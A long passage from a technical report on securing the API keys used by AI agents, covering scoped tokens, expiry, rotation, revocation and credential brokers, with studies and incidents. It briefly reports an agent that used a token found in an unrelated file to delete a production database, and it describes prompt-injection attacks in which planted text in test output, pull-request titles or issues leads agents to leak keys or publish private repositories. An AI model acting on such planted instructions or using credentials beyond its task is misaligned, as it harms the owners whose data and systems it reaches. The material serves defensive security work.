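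Dantuluri and Sundi found the gap that the broker addresses in three frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph, a popular one, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and its default settings allowed calls outside the task. They inspected the code of the other two, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits there either. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add the limits themselves.

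### When a service offers no narrow keys

Least privilege depends on services that offer narrow keys, and many don't. Railway offered no way to limit the actions of the token PocketOS needed. GitHub has worked on the problem for years, but its fine-grained tokens still have gaps. GitHub (2022) listed two to fix before it finished them. A token could not cover several organisations, and it could not cover repositories that its owner isn't a member of. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) announced the finished tokens with both gaps remaining, and GitHub's current documentation still lists them. An agent therefore needs a classic token to comment on a stranger's open-source project.

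The objection is right about those services, but the owner can often limit the account behind the key instead. A GitHub token never has more rights than the account that created it, so an owner can create a separate account for the agent and give it read-only access to the one repository. GitHub makes outside collaborators use classic tokens, so the agent's token would have the broad "repo" scope, but the account could do little more than read that repository and comment on its issues. A thief could read the code, which the fine-grained token would have prevented, but couldn't change it or reach anything else private. Similarly, the owner can give the agent a read-only login to a database.

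Sometimes the agent doesn't need a stored key. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* reports that agents running inside GitHub's automation can use its built-in token, so developers no longer have to create and store a personal one. PocketOS could have changed its domains by hand in Railway's dashboard and kept no token on disk. A company can also put a broad key behind a broker that lets through only certain requests.

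When a service offers only broad keys and the agent has to use one unattended, the owner can only weigh what the key could be used to destroy against what the agent is worth. Judging by the broad keys that Hush Security found in published files, many owners haven't considered this. Railway also had a narrower level of access, but the easiest way to get a key bypassed it, so better defaults would help owners who never think about scope.

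### Whether narrow rights get in the way

The other objection is that narrow rights make agents less useful. Nobody can predict everything a job will need, so the agent either gets stuck or keeps asking for permission. A user who has to approve requests all day stops reading them or, in Claude Code, picks "don't ask again".

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested the first half of this in *Authority Is Not a String*. Their harness, CapScope, separately calls a language model before the agent reads anything from the project. The model is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and it predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed list of rights that later text can't extend. Each helper agent then gets only the rights it needs. For example, the helper that runs the tests can't edit the code, so an instruction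 planted in the test output to replace a signing key has no effect.

In the CapScope evaluation, agents attempted five Python repair jobs with malicious instructions placed in five kinds of project content. Each combination ran three times, for 75 runs per system. The injected action went ahead in 3 runs with CapScope, against 33 to 47 with three less restrictive systems. CapScope finished 68 of the 75 repairs and the others finished 68 to 72, so agents with narrow rights completed at most four fewer repairs.

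This tradeoff looks much better than that of the strict written policy Fu and colleagues tested, though the two sets of tasks were very different. The gap makes sense because a written policy leaves the model to judge each request, and a cautious model refuses too much. CapScope lets the model try anything and blocks only what falls outside the list.

The test covered only five small jobs, and code repair is unusually predictable work. CapScope also does little to protect keys, because its read limits apply only to the file-reading tool, so the agent can still search other folders through the shell.

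The experiment doesn't show whether users tire of permission prompts, because Bouras and colleagues switched off the option to ask for extra rights. The number of prompts depends on where the limit is set. The owner of a fine-grained GitHub token chooses its permissions once, when creating it, and GitHub then refuses whatever the token doesn't cover without prompting anyone. Prompts become frequent when the harness starts with almost no rights and asks for each one as it is needed. To reduce them, the Model Context Protocol recommends that a server request related scopes together, which makes tokens slightly broader.

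An owner who sets routine rights in advance can reserve approval prompts for rare actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a production volume. A service can reduce the number of prompts further by making more actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS restore its database that Friday, even without a prompt beforehand.

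## Expiry, rotation and revocation

Narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a key. An owner can also limit how long the thief has to do it, in three ways:

- *Expiry* is a time, fixed when the service issues a credential, after which the service refuses it.
- *Rotation* is replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one.
- *Revocation* is making a credential stop working before it would expire.

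Expiry works even if nobody notices a leak, whereas revocation usually happens because somebody has noticed or suspects one. Owners rotate keys on a schedule or after a leak, and a complete rotation includes revoking the old key.

### How each one fails

Expiry causes trouble when nothing renews the credential automatically. An agent working overnight on a one-hour token will stop partway through the job, and its owner will be tempted to go back to a key that never expires. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance on login systems for research organisations, does not cover much automated work or some long sessions in which the user is present only at the start, and suggests that other methods may deal better with those risks.

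OAuth uses refresh tokens to replace expired access tokens, but a thief who copies both can keep renewing the access token. Expiry still helps when only the access token leaks, for instance into a log or the model's context. This kind of leak is more likely because the access token is sent with every request, while the refresh token is sent only to the authorization server.

Rotation does not stop a thief if the owner creates a new key but leaves the old one working. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) gives more detail on the leaked Amazon keys that the company retested in August. For 2,903 keys that still worked, the researchers could list the same user's other keys, and 398 of those users (13.7%) had a newer one. Some may have needed a second key for another purpose, but others had probably switched to the new key and forgotten to disable the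 leaked one.

Revoking a key may not invalidate tokens already issued in exchange for it. Many such tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, so a service can check them without contacting the authorization server, and AARC warns that revocation doesn't necessarily reach them. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key at 9:55 to get a one-hour token, and the owner revokes the key at 10:00. The thief can't get another token, but the first one works until 10:55. The service could check every token with the authorization server, which adds a request each time, or the server could issue shorter-lived tokens.

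When Amazon finds a customer's key in public, it can attach a policy that restricts the key but leaves it active, so the customer's programs may keep running. Truffle Security found this policy on 929 of 7,590 working user keys. Of those 929 keys, 112 had a version of the policy that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left them in place for about three years after Amazon flagged them as exposed.

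### The arithmetic of a short life

If a key lasts for time *T* and is equally likely to leak at any moment in its life, it stays valid for an average of *T*/2 after the leak. For a 90-day key, that is 45 days.

Suppose a thief needs time *d*, shorter than *T*, to find the key and try it. The key will have expired by then only if it leaked during the last *d* of its life, so the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*T*. If it does, the thief can use it for (*T* − *d*)/2 on average. The average misuse time, counting expired keys as zero, is the product of the two, (*T* − *d*)²/(2*T*).

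The value of *d* has to come from experiments. Entro Security put working Amazon keys with limited permissions in GitHub repositories, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in Reddit forums, then recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 at the fastest. Entro's page is undated, but GBHackers (2025) reported the results by 4 March 2025. Entro, which sells products for monitoring such keys, doesn't say how many it leaked, so the average could rest on only a few. Other experiments suggest that, if anything, the delay on GitHub is shorter. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* puts it at about five minutes before automated scanners pick up a key.

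The table uses Entro's figure for a thief who has to find a published key, and the ten seconds from hrbrmstr's study for one who takes a key straight from a server.

| Lifetime of the key | Alive after 17 minutes | Average misuse | Alive after 10 seconds | Average misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99.99% | 45 days | Over 99.99% | 45 days |
| 1 hour | 72% | 15 minutes | 99.7% | 30 minutes |
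| 15 minutes | 0% | None | 99% | 7 minutes |

Expiry therefore greatly shortens misuse but can't prevent fast misuse. A thief who needs ten seconds will almost always find a 15-minute token still valid, and seven minutes is long enough to copy a lot of data.

The gain from a shorter lifetime is larger when the harm grows with time, as when a thief runs up charges for AI models. Entro cites an estimate that a thief could spend more than $46,000 of a victim's money in a day. At that rate, a thief who starts 17 minutes after the leak, the average delay, would spend on average about $500 with a one-hour token and about $2 million with a 90-day key if nobody noticed. Most owners would notice long before then, but in METR's case three weeks passed.

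The zero in the table understates the risk because it assumes a thief of average speed. Entro's fastest thief would have found a 15-minute token still valid 40% of the time (1 − 9/15). Both figures also assume that keys leak at random points in their lifetime, but people often paste a key into a settings file on the day they create it. If they publish the file that day, the thief can use the key for nearly its whole lifetime.

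Expiry works much better against thieves who are slow to find a leaked credential. If someone reads a log two days after a program wrote a credential to it, a 90-day key will still be valid 98% of the time, but a one-hour token will always have expired.

### Keys that stay up for years

Many keys never expire. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for working credentials, using a public archive from September 2025 that stores pages as a browser loads them, including the code that runs in the browser. The scanner TruffleHog found about 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services, such as Amazon, Stripe and OpenAI. The researchers tested each string with its service, and 1,748 worked. The true number is higher, because they found 557 types of credential but tested only those for these 14 services.

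A search for the first 15 characters of each key in older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. The longest had been up for 60 months, which was as far back as the search went. The average probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts, because a single crawl is far more likely to catch a key that stays up for two years than one that its owner removes in a week.

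Among the owners who explained their leak, a common cause was the build, the step that turns source code into the files a website serves. Even when the source code correctly refers to a key only by a variable name, the build tool can replace the name with the key itself and publish it. One owner's add-on did this with every environment variable, even those the page never used. Website owners therefore need to scan the finished files as well as keep keys out of the source code.

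Demir and colleagues emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of credentials that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting figures differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' tests.) After almost six months, 660 credentials still worked. Some owners told the researchers that their keys were harmless by design. A few may have been right, but several did not know how much their keys allowed.

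In autumn 2025, Truffle Security found about 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket. Six months after it reported them, 80.9% still worked, and 63.7% of the developers had made no attempt at a fix. Help Net Security reports that more than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

### Why deleting the text does not end the exposure

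Developers who do respond to a leak often delete the key from the file. The service knows nothing about the file, though, and will accept the key from anyone who has a copy. Truffle Security found several versions of this mistake:

- *Overwriting the file.* The developer replaces the key with a placeholder and saves the change. Git stores every earlier version, so anyone can still read the key in the project's history. This happened in 33% of the repositories with live secrets.
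- *Deleting the repository or making it private.* Scanners may have copied the key already, and an owner who has deleted the only visible copy may no longer know which key to revoke.
- *Rewriting the history.* Special tools can remove a key from every old version. The hosting site may still keep the removed version and show it to anyone who has its identifier.

Copies also spread beyond the owner's control, into web archives, training datasets and, as Chen and colleagues saw, other people's copies of a skill. Deleting the text still helps, because fewer people will come across the key later. On a site that thieves watch less closely, the owner may even delete the key before they find it. Truffle Security planted canary keys on three sites and recorded 43 uses in the first hour on GitHub, 2 on GitLab and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. But the owner can't tell whether somebody has already copied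 a key without using it, so revoking the key matters far more than deleting the text.

### Rotating a key without an outage

When no leak is suspected, the old and new keys can both work for a while, so that nothing breaks. Some services allow for this. According to Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys*, a user of Amazon's cloud can hold two access keys at once, and can reactivate a deactivated key until somebody deletes it. The order is:

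1. **Create** the new key, with no more scope than the job needs and an expiry date if the service offers one.
2. **Deploy** it to every program that uses the old one. This requires a list of those programs, which many owners don't have. An agent's MCP server receives its environment at launch, so it will go on using the old key until it restarts.
3. **Confirm** that each program works with the new key and that nothing still uses the old one. The service's log is better evidence than the settings files, because it also shows programs that the owner forgot.
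4. **Revoke** the old key. On Amazon's cloud the owner can deactivate it first, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then delete it.
5. **Review the logs** for requests that the owner's programs didn't make. Help Net Security advises looking for new keys, accounts and permissions that a thief may have created, since these survive the revocation.

The review shouldn't rely on one type of request. Many thieves start by asking which account a key belongs to, and defenders watch for that. The thieves Entro observed never made that request. One checked the account's spending, and another listed the AI models it could use.

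Having an agent rotate a key through its shell is risky. The service usually displays a new key once, at creation, so the key would go straight into the agent's context.

### When revocation comes first

If a key has leaked, keeping it valid while the new one is deployed prevents an outage but also gives the thief more time. If deployment takes four hours, a thief who needs 17 minutes to find the old key has over three and a half hours to use it. Truffle Security therefore recommends invalidating a leaked key immediately, then creating a new one and updating the programs. SANS advises creating the new key first and then deactivating the leaked one. This takes only seconds longer, as long as deactivation doesn't wait for the new key to be deployed.

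Revoking a leaked key before replacing it stops the owner's programs until they have the new key. This is usually the smaller harm, because the outage ends when the new key is deployed, while nobody can take back copied data. An owner might reasonably keep a key working for an hour if it can only read public information and a hospital's website depends on it. The owner can also follow the normal order, deploying the new key before revoking the old one, if a leak is only a remote possibility, such as when the key is in a backup that no outsider is known to have opened.

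Revocation also has to come first when the thief may still have access to the system that will receive the new key. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the automation of Trivy, a widely used open-source security scanner, and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says that the rotation was not fully comprehensive and that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid.

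On 19 March they used that access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code, so companies using those labels began running it without changing anything. The code collected cloud credentials, API tokens and other secrets from those companies' build systems, and Aqua told anyone affected to rotate every secret those systems could reach.

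OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* suggests that the attackers may have kept their access through the rotation because the team took a few days to revoke the old credentials instead of revoking them all at once. During that time, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets as the team issued them. Revoking every old credential before issuing any new ones would have prevented this, though it would have stopped the project's releases for a while.

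Unlike expiry, revocation can prevent misuse altogether if it happens within *d* of the leak. Truffle Security built a check that runs whenever somebody pushes code to GitHub, looks for GitHub tokens and revokes any that work. In a demonstration, the token stopped working 12 seconds after the push, compared with the five minutes that scanners usually need. That was a single test with the company's own tool, and it depended on GitHub letting a program revoke a token, which many services don't allow. It also wouldn't help against the ten-second thefts hrbrmstr reported, because those keys were taken straight from servers, where no such check was running.

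### Whether scheduled rotation is worth doing

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, forbids services from requiring users to change passwords periodically, where the previous edition only advised against it. An API key does much the same job as a password, so the same rule might seem to apply, and some people argue that scheduled key rotation is pointless.

NIST explained its rule against scheduled password changes in its published answers to questions about the earlier edition of its guidelines. It said that people pick weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. They also tend to alter the old password slightly, for example by increasing a number in it, so a thief who has last month's password can often guess this month's.

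None of this is true of an API key that the service generates at random. Nobody has to remember it, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. NIST's own guidelines also put time limits on random secrets, such as the session secret a website issues to keep a user logged in. A session secret is much more like an API key than a password is. At the highest of NIST's three security levels, the user must log in again within 12 hours, and at the middle level the recommended limit is 24 hours.

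The objection still partly applies, because people rotate many keys by hand. Each manual rotation is another chance to paste a key into a chat or a published file, and a person with twenty keys to replace each month will probably leave some old ones working. Automatic rotation avoids most of this. The other half of NIST's rule, that a service must force a password change if there is evidence of compromise, applies equally to keys.

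Clutch Security has a better argument against scheduled rotation, which is that attackers use leaked keys too quickly. It left AWS keys in many public places and found that attackers used those on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and those on some other sites within hours, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* reports Clutch's conclusion that rotating keys every 120, 90 or even 30 days creates a false sense of security. The arithmetic above supports this argument when thieves act fast. hrbrmstr makes the same point about nightly rotation, noting that a key that leaks at nine in the morning would still work for most of the day.

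But a thief who starts quickly may also continue for a long time, and scheduled rotation can cut that short. If a key leaks at a random moment and the thief would otherwise use it for 21 days, as in the METR case, rotating it every *T* days (for *T* of 21 or more) reduces the average misuse to 21 − 21²/(2*T*) days. The usual 90-day rotation would reduce it only to 18.5 days, and 30-day rotation to 13.7 days. Weekly rotation would reduce it to 3.5 days, and daily rotation to half a day.

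These figures hold only if the thief can't get the new key the same way as the old one. METR's login was off for several days, and during that time the attacker could have asked the agent for the new key.

Scheduled rotation and expiry help most with leaks that nobody knows about. Half of the 2,903 working Amazon keys whose age Truffle Security could check were more than five years old, so even a yearly rotation that disabled the old key would have ended those exposures long ago. Most of the accounts behind such keys seem to be abandoned experiments, and the median account spent three cents in July 2026. Owners won't rotate keys they have forgotten, but an expiry date set at creation would have disabled them anyway. Since no program still depended on these keys, letting them expire without automatic renewal would have done no harm.

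## Letting an agent use a key it cannot read

Narrow scopes, expiry and rotation limit the damage once somebody has a key. An owner can also try to keep the key from the agent by giving it to a separate program that adds it to the agent's requests.

### Holding a key and using a key

An agent holds a key if the key is in its context or anywhere its tools can read, because it can then copy the key into a message, a file or a web form. It can use a key if it can get a service to accept requests made with that key. An agent both holds and can use a key stored in a settings file or environment variable that its tools can read. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue that ordinary set-ups fail under prompt injection because the agent "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential".

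An agent can use an API key without reading it if a separate service holds the key and makes requests on the agent's behalf. The agent can't copy the key, but it could still get someone else's data if the service doesn't check each request carefully.

A broker uses a key on the agent's behalf, so the agent doesn't need to read it. A vault, or secret manager, stores credentials in encrypted form and gives them to programs that have permission to read them. If the harness fetches a key from a vault at start-up and puts it in the agent's environment, the vault protects the key only in storage, and the agent can then be persuaded to disclose it. The vault still helps, because there is no settings file for anyone to publish by mistake and the owner can replace the key in one place.

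Some agents can also call the vault themselves. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with a shell can request a secret from Amazon's vault and receive it as plaintext in its context. Amazon offers a skill that teaches the agent to write a reference to the secret instead, which a wrapper script then resolves, but calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". Some vaults can also use a key on a program's behalf without releasing it, but Jin and colleagues point out that this assumes the program is trustworthy, and an agent that reads strangers' text may not be.

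Whether the agent could print the key if it tried is a more useful test than the product's name, because companies also use "vault" for products that work as brokers. In many set-ups, the agent could print it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

The separation can also be built into a programming language. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a language of the same name for writing agents, in which a program gets an opaque handle instead of a key. The language provides no way to convert the handle to text, so the program can't put it in a prompt. This only helps people who write their agents in Turn.

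### One brokered request

Suppose an agent has to comment on issues in one GitHub repository. With a broker like CapSeal, the prototype that Jin and colleagues built, the request would go like this:

1. The owner gives the broker the GitHub token and a rule. The rule allows only GitHub's server, only the method that creates things (POST), and only the path for issue comments in that repository.
2. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which program is connecting, so it doesn't have to take the program's word for it.
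3. The agent names the connection it wants. The broker checks the owner's rules, may ask a person to approve, and returns a handle that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of uses.
4. The agent sends the handle with the text of its comment, plus a counter, a random value and the time, so that nobody can copy the message and send it again.
5. The broker checks the server, method, path, size and format of the request. It rejects any request in which the agent supplies its own authorization header. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to save the owner's work to the attacker's account, as in the Figma case.
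6. The broker adds the token and forwards the request to GitHub.
7. GitHub replies. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, makes a record of the request and passes the reply to the agent.

The token never enters the agent's context, and a hijacked agent can't send it to another server.

Jin and colleagues attacked CapSeal and two set-ups that gave the agent the key directly. When the attack tried to extract an API key, both direct set-ups leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the 100% leak rate is not an estimate of how often a real agent would comply. The researchers also tried to get each system to use its credential on a forbidden server or path. All these attempts failed, even without a broker, so they give no evidence that the broker's rules prevent misuse. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible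 compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### Corvic's test of its own broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). The agent's code runs in a sandbox and names a connector, Corvic's term for a connection to one service. The broker then adds the credential outside the sandbox.

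The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. The positive control was a call to the connector's own service, which should succeed. The negative controls were calls to other servers, which should not receive the key. Without the positive control, a sandbox with no network connection would also pass.

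| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| GitHub's account page, with no key in the code | GitHub accepted the request as coming from a signed-in user |
| The sandbox's 20 environment variables and its environment file | Nothing that looked like a credential |
| 12 usual locations for credential files, and folders for mounted secrets | None of the files existed, and the folders were empty or absent |
| The request to GitHub, as the agent's code saw it | No authorization header |
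| Three public "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive | No key in any reply |
| OpenAI's API, which neither connector was for | Refused, because the request had no key |
| The internal addresses where Amazon and Google machines collect temporary credentials | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 probes that the researchers counted gave the expected result. They scored the FRED connector's own call separately, and it failed, though no key leaked. The connector was unusable because it had been set up to send the key in an authorization header, while FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. FRED therefore replied that the key was missing.

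That failure also weakens the first experiment. The FRED connector never made a successful call, so finding no key at the echo services doesn't show that the broker keeps a working key away from them. Only the GitHub experiment had both a successful positive control and clean negative controls.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their test was small. They chose the probes themselves, did not repeat them to measure variation, and describe the study as a functional evaluation, not a certification. They searched for known key formats, so they could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. They also did not test redirects or a connector whose service had become malicious. The GitHub result is good evidence that this broker can hide a key from ordinary code in its sandbox. An independent test with an agent under attack would be more informative, and the researchers suggest running a standard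 prompt-injection benchmark next.

### A separate credential process in healthcare

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak could expose patients' records. Each agent would run in its own container, and a small helper program in a separate container, called a sidecar, would hold the agent's keys. To call a model, the agent sends its request to the sidecar at an address on the same machine. The sidecar adds the Anthropic key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can call, which servers it can reach and how much it can send.

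Maiti lists no checks on a request's method or path, so this sidecar is less strict than CapSeal. An agent with a GitHub connection could presumably do anything the GitHub token allowed. Separate network rules block traffic to servers the agent doesn't need, which matters because patient records can leak even when no key does. However, an agent that is allowed to reach GitHub could still post records there.

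The company had good reason to want a broker. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, and two settings files that every account on the machine could read. The company removed the keys from the start-up file and tightened the file permissions the same day.

Maiti presents the whole design as deployed in the abstract but calls it the "current migration target" in a later section. The most secure machines then in use still kept their keys in .env files with mode 600. The paper therefore shows why the company needed a broker but not how well one worked there.

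### What the main agent developers offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer brokers to developers who build agents on their platforms. The agent gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the key and uses it in ordinary commands. When a request leaves the sandbox for an approved server, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. Many existing command-line tools work this way without changes.

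Anthropic's version is a beta feature of Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that developers can restrict each key to certain servers and can have the proxy insert it only in a request's headers. If they rotate a key, running sessions pick up the new one without a restart. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in May 2026 that developers could also run the sandbox elsewhere, for example with the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall inserts the credentials.

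OpenAI has a similar feature, "domain secrets", for the containers where its models run shell commands. These containers have no outside network access until the developer allows specific domains, and each secret is tied to one domain. OpenAI advises developers to keep the list of allowed domains as short as the job allows.

Neither feature protects keys that a programmer keeps in a laptop's settings files. Two other products are closer to that case. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a broker that runs on the owner's machine, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for Docker Sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running coding agents.

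| Broker | Who gets the key | Gaps in the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults | Servers the developer lists, or any server if the developer sets no limit | Some tools need the real key; tokens obtained with the key reach the agent |
| OpenAI's domain secrets | The domain named for each secret | An allowed domain can still receive other stolen data |
| OpenClaw's proxy | Servers the owner lists by exact name | Off by default; doesn't cover commands in OpenClaw's own sandbox or on remote machines |
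| Docker's proxy | Services that the sandbox's configuration declares | One OAuth setting sends the real token into the sandbox |

OpenClaw also lets its agent ask for a key it doesn't have. The user types the key into a masked box that saves it directly to the store, so the user doesn't have to paste it into the chat. But the store also has an "agent-readable" type of entry, which OpenClaw gives to the agent's commands as plaintext, so a key that the owner saves as this type by mistake has no protection.

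### What a broker does not stop

When only a broker holds a key, the agent can't read it, so no prompt can make the agent disclose it. Auth0, which sells login systems, calls it the golden rule that owners shouldn't give an agent access to a secret they don't want it to reveal. Withholding it from the agent protects the key better than any training could, because repeated requests can't extract a key the agent doesn't have.

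A broker would also have limited the METR theft, because the thief would have had to keep working through the exposed agent and would have lost access once METR restored the login.

The argument holds only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the key. In the PocketOS case, a broker for the agent's other keys would not have helped, because the agent found the token in an unrelated file. Owners therefore have to find and remove every old copy.

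Even when the condition holds, four problems remain.

A hijacked agent can ask the broker to do anything the broker allows. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) collects incidents involving hijacked agents. In one from 2026, a malicious pull-request title got several coding agents to leak secrets from their environment. A broker would have prevented this leak by keeping the secrets out of that environment. In another, from 2025, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker never needed the token, and a broker that checked only the server name would have supplied it for every step.

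Checking the method and path would have stopped that attack if the rule had allowed requests only to the public repository. This check doesn't work for every service, because some, like Railway's API, take all operations as the same type of request to one address, whether the operation changes a domain or deletes a volume. A broker could have prevented the PocketOS deletion only by reading the request body, as CapSeal does when it checks a request's format.

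**Servers that repeat the key.** The broker has to send the key to the service, and the service may send it back. OpenClaw notes that its rules do not "prevent an allowed origin from reflecting credentials". An example in OpenAI's documentation has the model send a dummy key to a page on the public test service httpbin and report what it sees. The page returns the headers it receives, so the reply would contain the key unless something removed it. OpenAI says raw keys don't appear in the model's context, but it describes the substitution only for outgoing requests.

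A broker can search replies for the keys it holds, but it would miss a key that the service has encoded or a credential it has never seen. Anthropic warns that if a program uses a stored secret to get a session token, the new token reaches the sandbox unredacted.

An attacker can also make a legitimate service publish the key. If a hijacked agent posts its GitHub placeholder in a comment, a proxy that replaces placeholders anywhere in a request will put the real token in the comment, where anyone who can view it can read the token. Anthropic's header-only setting prevents this, but developers have to choose it, because by default the proxy also replaces placeholders in the body. OpenClaw's proxy also replaces them in bodies and web addresses.

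A broker holds many keys in one place, as AI gateways do, which makes it a more valuable target than a single agent. Suppose 20 agents each hold a different key, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen each year. The owner loses one key a year on average, and if the thefts are independent, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. If all 20 keys move to a broker with a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss falls to 0.2 keys a year, but a single break-in exposes all 20. The broker reduces the average loss as long as it is harder to break into than a typical agent.

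A broker that holds the key may not make it harder for the agent to read if both run under the same account. In September 2026 OpenClaw said it kept its secret store unencrypted in a file that only the owner's account could read. Any command the agent ran under that account could presumably read the file too, unless a sandbox blocked it. Jin and colleagues call the broker "a high-value target" and suggest running it in protected hardware. Running it in another account, container or machine is simpler and stops the agent from opening the broker's files.

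**Tools that need the real key.** Some programs check a key's format when they start and may reject a placeholder. Others, including many for Amazon's cloud, use the secret to sign each request, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. A broker can get around this by doing the work itself. For example, CapSeal runs approved commands over SSH, the standard way of logging in to remote machines, and gives the agent only the output. Each such method takes extra work to build, and an owner in a hurry may put the real key back in the environment. Docker's method also leaves out plain HTTP, because Docker deliberately never inserts credentials into unencrypted requests to outside servers.

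### Three views of where the protection belongs

Auth0 and Kenney and colleagues both argue that keys should be kept away from the model because it has equal access to everything in its context and can't reliably treat some of it as secret. Kenney and colleagues write that the model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point".

Ganesan thinks that the main fault is in the keys, and that vaults and proxies solve only part of the problem because the bearer token they hide still works for anyone who gets it. Ganesan would replace it with a separate private key for each service, kept permanently in the computer's security hardware. The owner signs a statement of which services and actions the agent may use and until when. The service then issues short-lived tokens that work only with that private key. For risky actions, the owner has to approve the specific request, on a phone if necessary.

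The third view is that better-behaved models will solve the problem. Hardly anyone in the security literature defends relying on the model's behavior alone, but owners rely on it whenever they leave a key in a readable file and tell the agent to keep it secret. The best evidence for this view is GPT-6.1-Sol's 50 refusals. Maiti's design has four layers, one of which is rules for the model, and Maiti calls that layer the most brittle.

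| What goes wrong | Broker with a broad, permanent key | Narrow, short-lived token in the context | Broad key, well-behaved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks the agent for the key | The agent has no key to give | The thief gets limited access for a short time | The model usually refuses |
| A stranger asks for a harmful action that the rules allow | It goes ahead | It goes ahead if the token covers it | The model usually refuses |
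| Malware runs on the agent's machine | It can send requests through the broker until the owner stops it | It can copy the token and use it until it expires | It takes the key |

The views conflict most over how much services must change. A broker works with services as they are, whereas Ganesan's design needs services to accept new kinds of proof. The design uses existing standards to make that easier, but Ganesan hasn't built the system. The views also differ on what counts as a leak. Someone who wants keys kept away from the model would consider any token in the context a failure, even a caller-bound one that a thief couldn't use.

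A broker can also lead owners to give an agent a more powerful key, because they believe the agent can't leak it. This would be a mistake, since a broker doesn't change what a key allows. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of a secret pasted into a prompt at 25 before their broker and 4 after it, but the danger of a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they are plausible.

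The first two approaches combine well. Anthropic's vaults can hold an OAuth refresh token and use it to renew the access token, so the access token can expire quickly and the agent never sees either one. OpenClaw applies the same idea to the broker itself by giving each command its own proxy password, which stops working when the command ends. Ganesan's design uses an ordinary broker for services that can't accept its signatures.

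Better models are most useful for requests that the broker and the token both allow. If the agent may comment on issues, neither can check whether the user wants a particular comment. The model can sometimes judge this, and so can a person, but people tire of approving requests. Ganesan proposes asking only about actions that the owner has marked as needing approval, and concedes that user studies are needed to show whether people read those prompts carefully.
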